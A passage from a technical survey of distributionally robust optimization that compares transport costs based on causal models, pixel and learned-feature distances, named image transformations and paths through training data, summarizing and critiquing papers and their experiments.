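A *structural causal model* has one equation per variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything else that affects the variable, and the noise terms are usually assumed to be independent of one another. In the lending example, schooling equals its noise term, u₁, and income is 2 × schooling + u₂. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects but no equations, so it contains less information than the model.

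A causal transport cost measures changes in the noise. If u₁ rises by 1, schooling rises by 1 and income by 2, at a cost of 1. To raise schooling by 1 and keep income where it was, the adversary must also lower u₂ by 2, which brings the cost to 5. A squared-distance cost on the features themselves would reverse these two costs. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, used noise changes of this kind to study the advice that tells a rejected applicant what to change. They proved that the lowest-cost advice can fail under arbitrarily small uncertainty about the applicant's features.

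If all the equations are linear, they have the form x = Ax + u, where A holds the direct effects of the features on one another. With B = I − A, this becomes Bx = u, or x = B⁻¹u. The squared distance between two noise vectors is then

$$\|u'-u\|^2=(x'-x)^\top B^\top B\,(x'-x),$$

which is a Mahalanobis cost with Λ = BᵀB. If labels stay fixed, the Λ⁻¹ penalty from the section on learned metrics applies, and it simplifies to

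$$\sqrt{\beta^\top (B^\top B)^{-1}\beta}=\|B^{-\top}\beta\| .$$

Each entry of B⁻ᵀβ is the total effect of one noise term on the prediction. It equals the coefficient of that term's own feature plus the term's effect through features further down the graph.

Take the coefficients 2 and 1 again, and let x₂ equal a·x₁ plus noise. A unit of noise in x₁ changes the prediction by 2 directly and by a through x₂, so the total effects are 2 + a and 1:

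| Effect a of x₁ on x₂ | Total effect of x₁'s noise | Total effect of x₂'s noise | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.16 |

For the case a = −2, suppose x₁ is the dose of a blood pressure drug and x₂ is blood pressure, and each unit of the drug lowers pressure by 2. A risk score of 2x₁ + x₂ counts the dose as a sign of illness. If doctors start prescribing one more unit, the score rises by 2 from the dose and falls by 2 from the pressure, so the change doesn't affect the score and the penalty leaves it out. At a = 1, the two effects add together, and Euclidean distance understates the risk.

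### Counterfactual twins at distance zero

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, combine this idea with the free moves of Sensitive Subspace Robustness. In their example, gender affects schooling, and both affect income:

$$E=G+u_E,\qquad I=G+2E+u_I .$$

A man (G = 1) has schooling 1 and income 1, with noise terms 0 and −2. His *counterfactual twin*, who has the same noise terms but G = 0, is a woman with schooling 0 and income −2. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in schooling and income, the twins are 4 apart, although they differ only in gender and its consequences.

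Ehyaei and colleagues therefore define a causally fair dissimilarity function, which must be zero between twins and small for small changes in the other noise terms. They prove that any such function that satisfies the triangle inequality depends only on the noise of the non-sensitive features. In their setup, labels cannot change. If a sensitive attribute has causes of its own, setting it to a new value can produce a record that the original equations never generate. The same three researchers give a small example of this in *Causal Fair Metric* (2023). They solve the problem by cutting the arrows into the attribute and treating its value as given.

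The 2024 paper proves a duality theorem for this cost. In its dual formula, the adversary first replaces each record by its worst twin for free, and then buys noise moves at the usual rate λ. For linear equations, squared error and Euclidean distance between noise terms, the result is

$$\text{worst-case RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_a r_i(a)^2}\;+\;\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j t_j^2}.$$

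Here r_i(a) is the residual of record i's twin with attribute value a, and t_j is the total effect of the noise in non-sensitive feature j. If the attribute has an unlimited range, its total effect on the prediction must be zero.

A credit score of E + I shows how this differs from setting the transport cost to zero for changes in the gender column alone. The score ignores recorded gender, so changing that column doesn't affect it. But the total effect of gender on the score is 1 + 3 = 4, so twins get scores 4 apart. Closing the gap without changing the other coefficients requires a coefficient of −4 on gender. Two applicants with identical schooling and income would then get different scores because of their gender. Whether that is fair is disputed, and some anti-discrimination rules would probably forbid it.

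For nonlinear equations and small budgets, Ehyaei and colleagues give an approximation with the same two parts, the average loss of the worst twins plus a term for the slope of the loss. The printed formula uses the steepest slope among all twins, which seems too high. If one twin has a loss of 1 and a flat slope, and the other has a loss of 0.2 and a steep slope, a tiny budget cannot raise the second twin's loss above the first's, so the second slope should not count. This problem does not arise with linear equations and a linear score, because the usual losses are then steepest where they are highest.

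### Results with estimated equations

Since the equations are rarely known, the paper also bounds the extra loss from estimating them. Suppose the estimated distance between any two records is off by at most a multiple of N^(−η), where N is the number of records. The worst-case loss of the trained model then exceeds the best achievable one by an amount that shrinks like N^(−1/2) or N^(−η), whichever is slower. This guarantee is stronger than the one for Sensitive Subspace Robustness in one respect, since it allows a model to treat twins differently. It depends heavily on the assumed error rate, though, because more data removes the error in the distance only if the graph is right.

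The experiments fit linear equations to census income data and to COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, with sex as the sensitive attribute. A simulated dataset has known equations. All methods train a logistic regression, over 100 random seeds. "Twins" in the table is the share of people whose twin would get a different decision:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, causal cost | Twins, ordinary | Twins, adversarial | Twins, causal cost |
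|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Simulated | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

On COMPAS and the simulated data, the causal cost nearly removes the differences between twins and lowers accuracy by two or three points. The simulation also shows why ordinary training does badly. Its features are X₁ = 2A + u₁ and X₂ = A − X₁ + u₂, where A is the sensitive attribute, and the label depends on X₁ + X₂, which equals A + u₂. The noise u₁ cancels, as in the drug example, but the sum always differs by 1 between twins. The best score therefore puts about 34% of people on the opposite side of the boundary from their twin, close to the 38% in the table.

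The census result is much less attractive. Ordinary training treated only 2% of twins differently, and eliminating those differences lowered accuracy by six points. Unless the preprocessing changed the share of high earners, a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. It would be more accurate than the causal model and would also treat all twins alike. The share of decisions that small noise moves could flip also rose slightly, from 3% to 4%, which Ehyaei and colleagues attribute to a poor linear fit.

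On both real datasets, the twins in the test come from the same fitted equations as the training cost, so the test would not detect an error in those equations. The comparison also omits Sensitive Subspace Robustness, the most similar method without a causal model, and the experiments do not include a shift between training and test data.

### Sets that keep the equations

A causal cost still lets the adversary coordinate the noise terms. The adversary can add schooling for exactly those applicants whose income noise it lowers, even though the model assumes that schooling noise and income noise are independent. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi rule this out in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025). Their set contains only distributions that follow the original equations with independent noise, and a transport plan has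 to move each noise term separately.

*Optimal transport and Wasserstein distances for causal models* (Cheridito and Eckstein, 2023) restricts the transport plan to respect the causal graph. One reason is that the average effect of a treatment can differ greatly between distributions that are almost identical in ordinary Wasserstein distance. Suppose sicker patients get a drug more often, and a blood test reads 0.001 for them and 0 for everyone else. Moving every reading to 0 barely changes the distribution in Wasserstein distance, but afterwards nobody can adjust for sickness, and the estimated effect of the drug changes completely. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) similarly proves that the best value achievable by decisions that respect the graph changes continuously under the restricted distance but may jump under the ordinary one. *Contextual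 Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) adds a smoothing term to a restricted distance. In this literature, "causal" usually describes the transport plan rather than the cost.

At a given radius, the set that keeps the equations lies inside the set that respects the graph, which lies inside the ordinary Wasserstein set. Ehyaei and colleagues compare the two smaller sets on simulated age and education, where education is a multiple of age plus noise. For the average squared difference between the two variables, the worst case over the graph-respecting set was higher than over the equation-keeping set, by 5.5% at a radius of 0.1 and 29.6% at 0.4. For the squared sum, it was at most 1.9% higher. These figures are rough because they come from 10,000 randomly generated distributions per set, which can easily miss the worst one.

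Independent noise also makes better use of a sample, because any schooling noise in the data can be combined with any income noise. If the equations are right, then with unsquared distance, halving the distance between the sample and the true distribution takes only four times as much data, regardless of the number of features. But this set has no duality theorem yet, so there is no penalty to add to a training loss, and the paper does not train a model.

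### When the graph is wrong

Suppose x₁ raises x₂ by 1 per unit, so the correct penalty is 3.16. A user who leaves out the arrow from x₁ to x₂ gets the Euclidean penalty of 2.24 and underestimates shifts that start in x₁. An unnecessary arrow does less harm if it points the right way, because the fitted effect will be close to zero. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in a fairness audit. Its discrimination measure was 0.430 with the correct graph and 0.445 with an unnecessary arrow, but 0.012 without the arrow from the sensitive attribute to the decision.

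If both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1, the equation with the arrow reversed, x₁ = 0.5x₂ + noise, fits the data exactly as well as the true one. With a transport cost of 1 per unit of noise, the penalty becomes 2.83. If the user measures each noise term in its own standard deviations, both graphs give 3.16, which is the standard deviation of the predictions. With noise measured that way, every linear causal model that reproduces the covariance matrix Σ of the features leads to Λ = Σ⁻¹, the metric based on the spread of the data. As shown earlier, robust regression then only shrinks all the least-squares coefficients by the same factor. So for a linear model without sensitive attributes, the graph matters only if the user has a reason to give the noise terms unequal transport costs per standard deviation, for example because a school reform will change schooling but not luck in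 the job market.

For a free attribute, the direction of the arrow always matters. If x₁ is sensitive, the true graph requires β₁ + β₂ = 0. The reversed graph and the graph without the arrow both require β₁ = 0, which leaves the scores of true twins β₂ apart. The census equations could have this problem because they include arrows from sex to education and working hours but none to marital status. If men and women in the data differ in how often they are married, a classifier can use marriage as a stand-in for sex, and the twin test will not detect this. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) reversed the arrows of a model that generates medical images for training. The model lost its advantage over non-causal models and did no better than the worse of two alternatives in each case.

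A hidden common cause has a similar effect. If parents' wealth raises both schooling and income, each unit of schooling can appear to raise income by 2 when it has no effect at all. The causal cost of a reform that adds one unit of schooling and leaves incomes unchanged is then 5, compared with 1 under Euclidean distance. In *Causal Fair Metric*, Ehyaei and colleagues argue that neither observed data nor experiments are guaranteed to identify the right metric without assumptions about the causal model, so they rely on people's judgments of which records are similar.

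### When the equations change

A causal model that was correct for past data can later become wrong. Suppose patients become resistant to the blood pressure drug, so that the effect of a dose falls from −2 to 0. Each patient's pressure then rises by twice the dose. In the old equations, this is a change in the noise of blood pressure, and it costs 4 times the average squared dose. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) uses this translation to argue that moving the noise also absorbs modest errors in the equations. This holds for small changes. If the average squared dose is 1, a drift in the effect from −2 to −1.9 costs only 0.01. But the complete loss of the effect costs 4, so a user who set the budget at 1 to cover an extra unit of the drug is not protected against it. The risk score is also most exposed to this change, because it removes the cancellation that kept the penalty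 low, and each extra unit of the drug now adds 2 to the score. The stricter set that keeps the equations excludes the change at any radius, because the translated noise in blood pressure depends on the dose.

The causal cost still keeps labels fixed, even when schooling and income rise together and both make repayment more likely. Suppose instead that the outcome changes with the features, and equals γ·x plus noise that stays fixed. Moving the features by d then changes the outcome by γ·d and the prediction by β·d, so the penalty becomes √δ‖B⁻ᵀ(β − γ)‖, which is zero for a model with the true causal coefficients γ. This agrees with the standard result, cited in *Anchor regression* (2018), that causal models predict equally well however strongly someone intervenes on the features. According to the same paper, this invariance reduces accuracy when the shift is moderate or absent. The invariance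 also depends on the outcome equation staying the same. Berarducci and colleagues need a similar assumption, that the average outcome given its causes is stable, to interpret their coefficients causally.

If the equations in a causal model may change, one option is to limit how far each can move. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) does this for policies that choose actions from logged data, using a class of causal models as the set of plausible test conditions. The user then has to decide, for example, how much a drug's effect could plausibly weaken, a question they can discuss with a doctor.

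## Images: distance in pixels, in learned features and under named transformations

A single pixel means almost nothing on its own, unlike a dose or a blood pressure reading, which a doctor can use to judge how far a drug's effect might weaken. A computer stores a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the obvious transport cost treats them like 3,072 columns of a table. Researchers have also measured the distance between images using the features a neural network computes, the size of a named transformation such as a colour shift, and paths through the training images.

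### What pixel distance measures

The Euclidean distance between a photograph and an altered copy is the square root of the summed squared changes. For a 32 by 32 photograph, this gives:

| Change | Pixel distance |
|---|---|
| Noise of 2/255 on every number, too faint to notice | 0.43 |
| Every number raised by 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Green halved, from 0.4 to 0.2 everywhere | 6.4 |
| New background over half the picture, 0.3 away in every number | 11.8 |

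Robustness tests on such photographs commonly allow a distance of 0.5, which covers only the noise. With squared distance as the cost, the new background costs about 550 times as much as a move of length 0.5.

Moving an object slightly can also produce an image far from the original in pixel distance. Suppose a scanned digit 1 is a white stroke on black, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Erasing it changes 20 pixel values by 1, a distance of √20 ≈ 4.5. Moving it one pixel to the left changes 40 values by 1, a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3, so the original is closer to a blank page than to the shifted digit. A small rotation has the same effect at the ends of the stroke, which move sideways.

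Pixel distance also puts a red 3 closer to a red 8 than to a green 3. If a red digit's pixel values form a vector of length 9.2, the same digit in green is √2 × 9.2 ≈ 13 away. A different red digit of the same length is at most that far away, and usually closer because the strokes overlap.

### Squared pixel distance and its certificate

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) use the feature-only cost with squared pixel distance, ‖x′ − x‖². As in Stable Adversarial Learning, they fix λ and train on altered records. For each image x_i, they run 15 steps of gradient ascent to search for the x that maximizes the loss minus λ‖x − x_i‖². Training this way penalizes networks whose loss changes quickly with the pixels.

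Gradient ascent reliably finds the worst move only if there is a single peak. If the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the transport term outweighs that curvature when λ exceeds L/2, leaving one peak. This requires a smooth network. For networks built from the common ReLU function, which has a kink, finding the worst move is NP-hard.

The method comes with a certificate. The dual formula takes the minimum over λ, so any single λ gives an upper bound:

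$$\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{OT}_c(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell\;\le\;\lambda\delta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_x\big\{\ell(x,y_i)-\lambda\|x-x_i\|^2\big\}+\varepsilon_n .$$

Here P is the distribution that generated the training data, and ε_n is a sampling error term that shrinks with more data. With high probability, the bound holds for every budget at once. It limits the average loss and therefore the error rate, because a misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the average loss is at most 0.1, at most about 14% of images are misclassified.

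The certificate gives no guarantee for any individual image, and it soon becomes uninformative as the budget δ grows. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues trained with λ ≈ 0.37. Guessing among ten digits has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3, and the bound's λδ term alone exceeds that once δ passes 6.25, whereas moving the thin digit 1 by one pixel has a transport cost of 40. A smaller λ would give a better bound for large budgets, but the adversary's problem would then have several peaks, and gradient ascent may miss the highest. Even at λ ≈ 0.37, the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images.

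The sampling term is another weakness. It grows with the complexity of the network, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical use. They leave it out of their plots and also give a version of the guarantee without it, which covers shifts of one particular set of test images.

All the methods they compared, including ordinary training, classified at least 99% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly. Their method matched or beat the other defences under small attacks but did worse under large ones. So the certificate and the experiments both concern changes that people barely notice.

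The same training method worked under much larger changes in a task where distance has a physical meaning. A controller had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 400 steps, and the adversary changed the state, such as the pole's angle. With a pole twice as heavy as in training, the ordinary controller lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one 334. With much stronger gravity, the figures were 190 and 399. Small changes to the state probably imitate the effect of a heavier pole fairly well, but a new camera or a new street can't be imitated by moving pixels a little.

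### A limit on the average is harder to meet

Many robust image classifiers are trained against an adversary with a separate limit for each image, the infinite-power case from linear regression. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) tests recent classifiers of this kind against an adversary who must meet the limit only on average across images. One of them correctly classifies 73.9% of unaltered photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its accuracy falls to 39% when the adversary may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Accuracy falls below 15% when 8/255 limits only the root mean square, across images, of each image's largest change, and to about 2% when the same number limits only the mean.

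The adversary doesn't need to perturb the 26% of images that the classifier already gets wrong, which alone raises the average allowance for the rest to 10.8/255. It can also shift budget from images that are hard to flip to easier ones. Robustness to a per-image limit is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a Wasserstein budget of the same size.

### Moving each image separately

The training method of Sinha and colleagues searches for each image's worst version separately. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this wastes transport cost unless λ is very large. A λ large enough to guarantee a single peak is impractical for ordinary networks, because the images then hardly move and robust training turns back into ordinary training.

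Their two-dimensional example shows where the waste comes from. The loss has a low peak on the right and a high one on the left, λ is 3, and gradient ascent starts from two records:

| Record | Where ascent takes it | Cost | Cost if the two destinations are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (2.17, 1.98) | 11.0 | 17.8 |
| (1, −1) | (−3.96, −2.00) | 25.6 | 10.2 |
| Total | | 36.6 | 28.0 |

The records have crossed over, so swapping their destinations produces the same worst-case distribution at a 23% lower transport cost. The adversary can do better still here, because the loss is about 469 at the left destination and 159 at the right one. Sending the first record to the left destination as well raises its net gain from 126 to 415.

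An optimal plan never has such crossings, and the paper proves that the adversary falls short of the true worst case by at least λ times the wasted cost. It proposes two remedies. In the first, after some steps of ascent, each image in a training batch switches to whichever destination in the batch suits it best, and the ascent resumes. The other trains a second network to move all the images. This network is the gradient of a convex function, which rules out wasteful crossings.

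The main test used CIFAR-10, photographs in ten classes. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks, here limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 contain newly collected photographs of the same ten classes, and the corruptions include noise, blur and weather effects. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted, average | Corrupted, most severe |
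|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 83.1 | 81.9 | 68.4 |
| Separate ascent | 90.1 | 48.9 | 80.3 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 69.7 |
| Limit per image | 90.1 | 50.3 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 70.1 |
| Shared destinations | 91.4 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 74.5 |
| Convex map | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 82.8 | 74.0 |

The convex map gains almost nine points over separate ascent against AutoAttack, but saved transport cost probably explains little of the gain. The waste measured for separate ascent was 0.0008, and the squared length of a test attack is 0.25. If the training moves were about that long, the waste was about a third of a percent of their squared length. One competing method wasted seven times as much as separate ascent and was slightly more robust than it. The new methods may help mainly because they find more harmful destinations.

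Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe the results on newly collected photographs as genuine generalization. That is fair compared with other robust methods, but ordinary training did better than every robust method on both collections, beating the convex map by 4.6 and 3.0 points. The convex map also lost more accuracy than ordinary training when the photographs changed (8.9 points against 6.0 on CIFAR-10.1). The gains over ordinary training came under attacks and under corruptions, especially severe ones. A better adversary makes the network more robust to the shifts that pixel distance covers, which don't include a new set of photographs.

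### Distance in the network's own features

One response to the failings of pixels is to measure distance after a network has processed the image. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, use the output g(x) of the last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes its prediction:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2 & \text{if } y'=y,\\ \infty & \text{if } y'\neq y.\end{cases}$$

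Measuring transport cost between learned features relies on earlier findings that distances between these features tend to reflect what a picture shows. Adding colour to a grey digit changes many pixels but ideally few features, so its transport cost should be low.

The penalty follows from the small-move calculation. Let θ_j be the final-layer weights for class j and p_j the probability that the network gives that class. For an image of class y, the adversary adds about

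$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big\|\theta_y-\sum_j p_j\theta_j\Big\|^2$$

to the loss. (The paper's main text omits the 2, but its proof includes it.) The penalty pulls the average of the class weights towards the weights of the correct class, whereas ordinary penalties pull all weights towards zero.

Training starts from 10,000 MNIST digits, which are white on black. In each round, gradient ascent creates an altered copy of every image and adds it to the data. The test sets are MNIST-M (digits over coloured photographs), SVHN (house numbers photographed in the street), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (digits scanned from envelopes), none of which the training used. With λ = 1, accuracy was:

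| Test set | Ordinary training | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.283 | 0.284 | 0.335 |
| MNIST-M | 0.548 | 0.557 | 0.584 |
| SYN | 0.406 | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| USPS | 0.789 | 0.778 | 0.768 |

After four rounds, accuracy rose by between 3.5 and 5.2 points on the three test sets that look least like MNIST and fell by two points on the most similar one. The model still misclassified two thirds of the house numbers.

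The transport cost may account for little of this gain. Volpi and colleagues tried eleven values of λ, the weight on the transport cost, from one millionth to ten thousand. After four rounds, accuracy on the house numbers was between 0.304 and 0.346 for all of them, with no clear trend. The limited number of ascent steps, or simply having five times as many images, may matter more. Feature distance did better than pixel distance in the paper's comparison, but both used the same λ, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ambiguity set's shape from that of its size.

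A second experiment trained networks to label every pixel of computer-generated street scenes as road, car and so on. The score is the percentage overlap between the predicted and true regions. For a network trained on a highway at night, the score rose from 13.9 to 24.8 on a city at night and from 13.2 to 22.9 on the same city in spring. Most other combinations also improved, but when the training scenes showed a city in spring, the score fell in nine of ten test conditions.

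### The circularity of learned distances

The features in this cost come from the network that the cost is supposed to make robust. If those features give too much or too little weight to some difference between images, the distances will too.

Suppose that colour predicts the label in the training data, as with the red and green digits used to test learned feature weights, and that the last hidden layer has two units. One is 5 for a red digit and −5 for a green one, and the other is 1 for the shape of a 3 and −1 for the shape of an 8. Recolouring a digit then has a transport cost of ½ × 10² = 50, while redrawing a 3 as an 8 has a transport cost of ½ × 2² = 2. If the final layer gives both units equal weight, the adversary changes shape five times as much as colour, relative to the values each normally takes. It produces 3s that look partly like 8s but keep the label 3. Training on these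 images teaches the network to rely less on shape, when the user wants it to rely more on shape.

A feature-space cost also gives the network little protection against imperceptible noise. An attack changes the features a lot through tiny changes in pixels, so the attacked image is far from the original in feature space and counts as an unlikely shift. A change that the features do not register has zero transport cost, but it does not affect the network's predictions either. If an adversary removes a tumour from a scan without altering the features, the loss stays the same, so robust training does not push the network to start registering tumours.

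A network can even lower the penalty without becoming more robust. If training multiplies all the features by 10 and divides the final-layer weights by 10, every prediction stays the same but the penalty drops to a hundredth of its value. Training can cause this kind of distortion itself, whereas in linear regression a user could cause it by choosing different units.

Taking the features from a separate, frozen network prevents this last problem. In one experiment by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, a network trained earlier on a large photo collection turns each CIFAR-10 image into 512 features, and only a linear classifier on top is trained. Their convex map did better than an unconstrained one on unaltered images and slightly better under most attacks. But the test attacks also moved the features directly, and perhaps no photograph has the features the adversary chose. A frozen network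 still misses whatever it did not learn to represent. It can help if its training data were broad enough that it learned to represent what the new task needs, which the experiment does not test.

### The size of a named transformation

Users who can name the change they expect don't need a network to define distance. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, start from a transformation T(x, t) that alters image x by an amount t, and use the smallest amount that turns one image into the other:

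$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\min\{\|t\|:\;T(x,t)=x'\} & \text{if } y'=y \text{ and some } t \text{ achieves this},\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2 raised to the powers t₁, t₂ and t₃, then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. Halving green relative to the other two colours has size 1, regardless of the image's size or the pixel distance between the original and the shifted image. A budget of 0.25 lets the adversary halve green in a quarter of the images, or reduce it by 16% in all of them.

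The certificate comes from randomizing the input. Before classifying an image, the model applies a random transformation to it, for example a colour shift whose three amounts are normal with standard deviation σ. If two images differ by a shift of size d, the two sets of randomized versions largely overlap. Their total variation distance is at most ψ(d) = erf(d/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function, so the model's expected accuracy on the two images differs by no more than that. Since ψ rises ever more slowly, its average over all the moves in a transport plan is at most its value at the average move. Hence

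$$\text{accuracy after the shift}\;\ge\;\text{accuracy before}-\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

With σ = 1, a shift within a budget of 0.25 can lower accuracy by at most 10 points, and one within a budget of 1.41 by at most 52. With a larger σ, the guaranteed accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows, but the randomized images are harder to classify, so accuracy before the shift is lower. The guarantee holds for any network, smooth or not, and applies directly to accuracy. Computing it for a CIFAR-10 model took about 25 seconds. With pixel distance as the cost, the same argument gives certified accuracy under small attacks.

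The proof requires that transforming an image by t and then by s equals transforming it by t + s. Colour shifts satisfy this exactly, and so do changes of hue, brightness and saturation as Kumar and colleagues define them. Rotations of a pixel grid satisfy it only roughly, because each rotation interpolates between pixels.

A model can handle some transformations without a budget. A hue shift turns every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. If the model first turns the wheel by a uniformly random angle, a photograph and its hue-shifted copy produce the same distribution of inputs. The certified accuracy then does not depend on the size of the shift. This amounts to giving hue shifts zero transport cost, much as Sensitive Subspace Robustness does for some linear directions. Kumar and colleagues do something similar for colour shifts with a model that uses one randomly chosen colour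 channel, and its certified accuracy is 87.1% at every budget.

A transformation can safely have zero transport cost only if it never changes the correct label. Hue changes can have zero cost for a classifier that separates ships from dogs, but not for one that separates ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. If rotation has zero cost, the adversary can turn every 6 by 180 degrees. The result looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6, so the model can't classify both the rotated 6 and a real 9 correctly.

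A finite transport cost does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the cost is the angle in degrees, the budget is 15, and a tenth of the digits are 6s. The user may be thinking of handwriting that tilts by about 15 degrees, but the adversary can instead turn five sixths of the 6s, a twelfth of all digits, by 180 degrees. With a squared cost and a budget of 15² = 225, the adversary can turn only 7% of the 6s. An infinite cost for angles above 45 degrees rules out these turns completely. Kumar and colleagues' bound would remain valid with such a cap, since the cap only removes distributions from the set, but the formula would not give a better number.

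Transformations that the user did not name have infinite cost. A new camera that tints every photograph and adds faint noise is therefore outside the set at any budget, even if the tint alone would have a very small cost. Adding the pixel distance that remains after the best transformation would make the cost finite, but the user would then have to decide how much noise is equivalent to a given amount of tint. Kumar and colleagues mention weather and facial expressions as changes that their fixed distances may not suit.

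### Distance along the data

Most lists of 3,072 numbers don't look like photographs. Real images occupy a small part of the space, often pictured as a curved surface, and a straight line between two of them usually leaves it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, argue that ordinary Wasserstein sets therefore contain many unrealistic distributions, which tend to be the worst-case ones. (Several of them also worked on Stable Adversarial Learning.)

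Their cost makes probability travel from one training record to the next. They connect each record to its k nearest neighbours, and write v_ij for the speed at which probability flows along the edge between records i and j, and κ_ij for the amount of probability available to flow. The squared distance between two sets of weights p⁰ and p¹ on the records is the least energy needed to get from one to the other in one unit of time:

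$$\min_{v}\int_0^1\frac12\sum_{(i,j)}\kappa_{ij}\,v_{ij}^2\;dt .$$

The adversary can only change the weights of existing records and never creates a new image. Since each record has its own label, the proportions of the labels may change too, which the other three costs rule out. For a small budget and n equally weighted records, the worst case raises the average loss by about

$$\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{\text{edges}}w_{ij}\,(\ell_i-\ell_j)^2},$$

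where w_ij is the weight of the edge. The penalty is high if the loss differs sharply between neighbouring records.

To find the worst case, the algorithm lets probability flow from records with low loss to neighbours with higher loss, for a fixed number of steps. Take three records in a chain, with equal weights, losses of 1, 2 and 5, and edge weights of 1. After one step of size 0.1, their weights are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.43. The third record gains only what the second one loses. A mislabelled record with a huge loss can likewise draw probability only from its neighbours at first, while a Kullback–Leibler adversary can shift weight to it from the whole dataset at once. (The full method adds a small term that keeps the weights from becoming too uneven.)

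The image experiment is another version of the test with red and green digits, with 5,000 training images. Colour is paired with the label one way in 85% of them, and the pairing is reversed in the other 15% and in all the test images. A classifier that recognised shape perfectly would again score about 0.80.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.867 | 0.116 |
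| Wasserstein, ordinary distance | 1.000 | 0.335 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1.000 | 0.287 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.839 | 0.420 |
| Distance along the data | 0.717 | 0.696 |

The result is much better than any competitor's and close to the ceiling. Two of the competitors evidently memorized the wrong labels, since they fit all the training data. But the task suits the method well, because about 750 training images already follow the test pattern. A model can prepare for the test by giving these images more weight, without needing any new kind of image.

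The paths also depend on pixel distance, because the graph apparently uses it to find neighbours. A red 3 is usually nearer to a red 8 than to a green 3, so most edges probably join digits of the same colour. This happens to help here, because weight can flow among the red digits from images that follow the common pattern to those that break it, which weakens the link between colour and label. But where pixel distance finds unsuitable neighbours, the paths will be unsuitable too.

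The number of neighbours k also matters. In a simulated regression, 95% of the data came from one group and 5% from another, with a misleading feature whose relation to the outcome differed between them. On test groups resembling the minority, the error was about 0.5 with k = 5 or k = 20, 0.65 to 0.69 with k = 100, and 0.84 to 0.89 for ordinary training. With 100 neighbours, edges began to connect the two groups directly. If every record is connected to every other and the budget is unlimited, the method becomes Kullback–Leibler reweighting. Too few neighbours can split the graph into separate pieces, and no probability can pass between them. Day and night photographs with nothing in between would then each keep their share of the probability at any budget.

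Liu and colleagues say in their appendix that their method does not cover test data off the surface of the training data. For example, if the training digits are all red or green, no budget lets the adversary create a blue one with their method. Under squared pixel distance, recolouring a typical digit blue costs about 170, 27 times the budget at which Sinha and colleagues' certificate on MNIST becomes worse than guessing.

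## Shifts recorded in real data and what they say about a cost

Many shifts in tabular data have already happened, so users don't have to imagine them as they do with blue digits. The same survey runs in every US state and in many years, so researchers can train a model on data from one state or year, test it on another and measure what went wrong. These comparisons are probably the best evidence for deciding which moves a transport cost should account for.

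In their 2023 paper *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues built WhyShift, a collection of shifts recorded in real data. Three of its five tables come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the tasks are to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, has moved house in the past year or has public health insurance. The other two tables are used to predict whether a taxi ride lasts at least half an hour, with data from four cities, and whether a road accident is severe, with data from 14 US states.

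### Splitting a drop in accuracy

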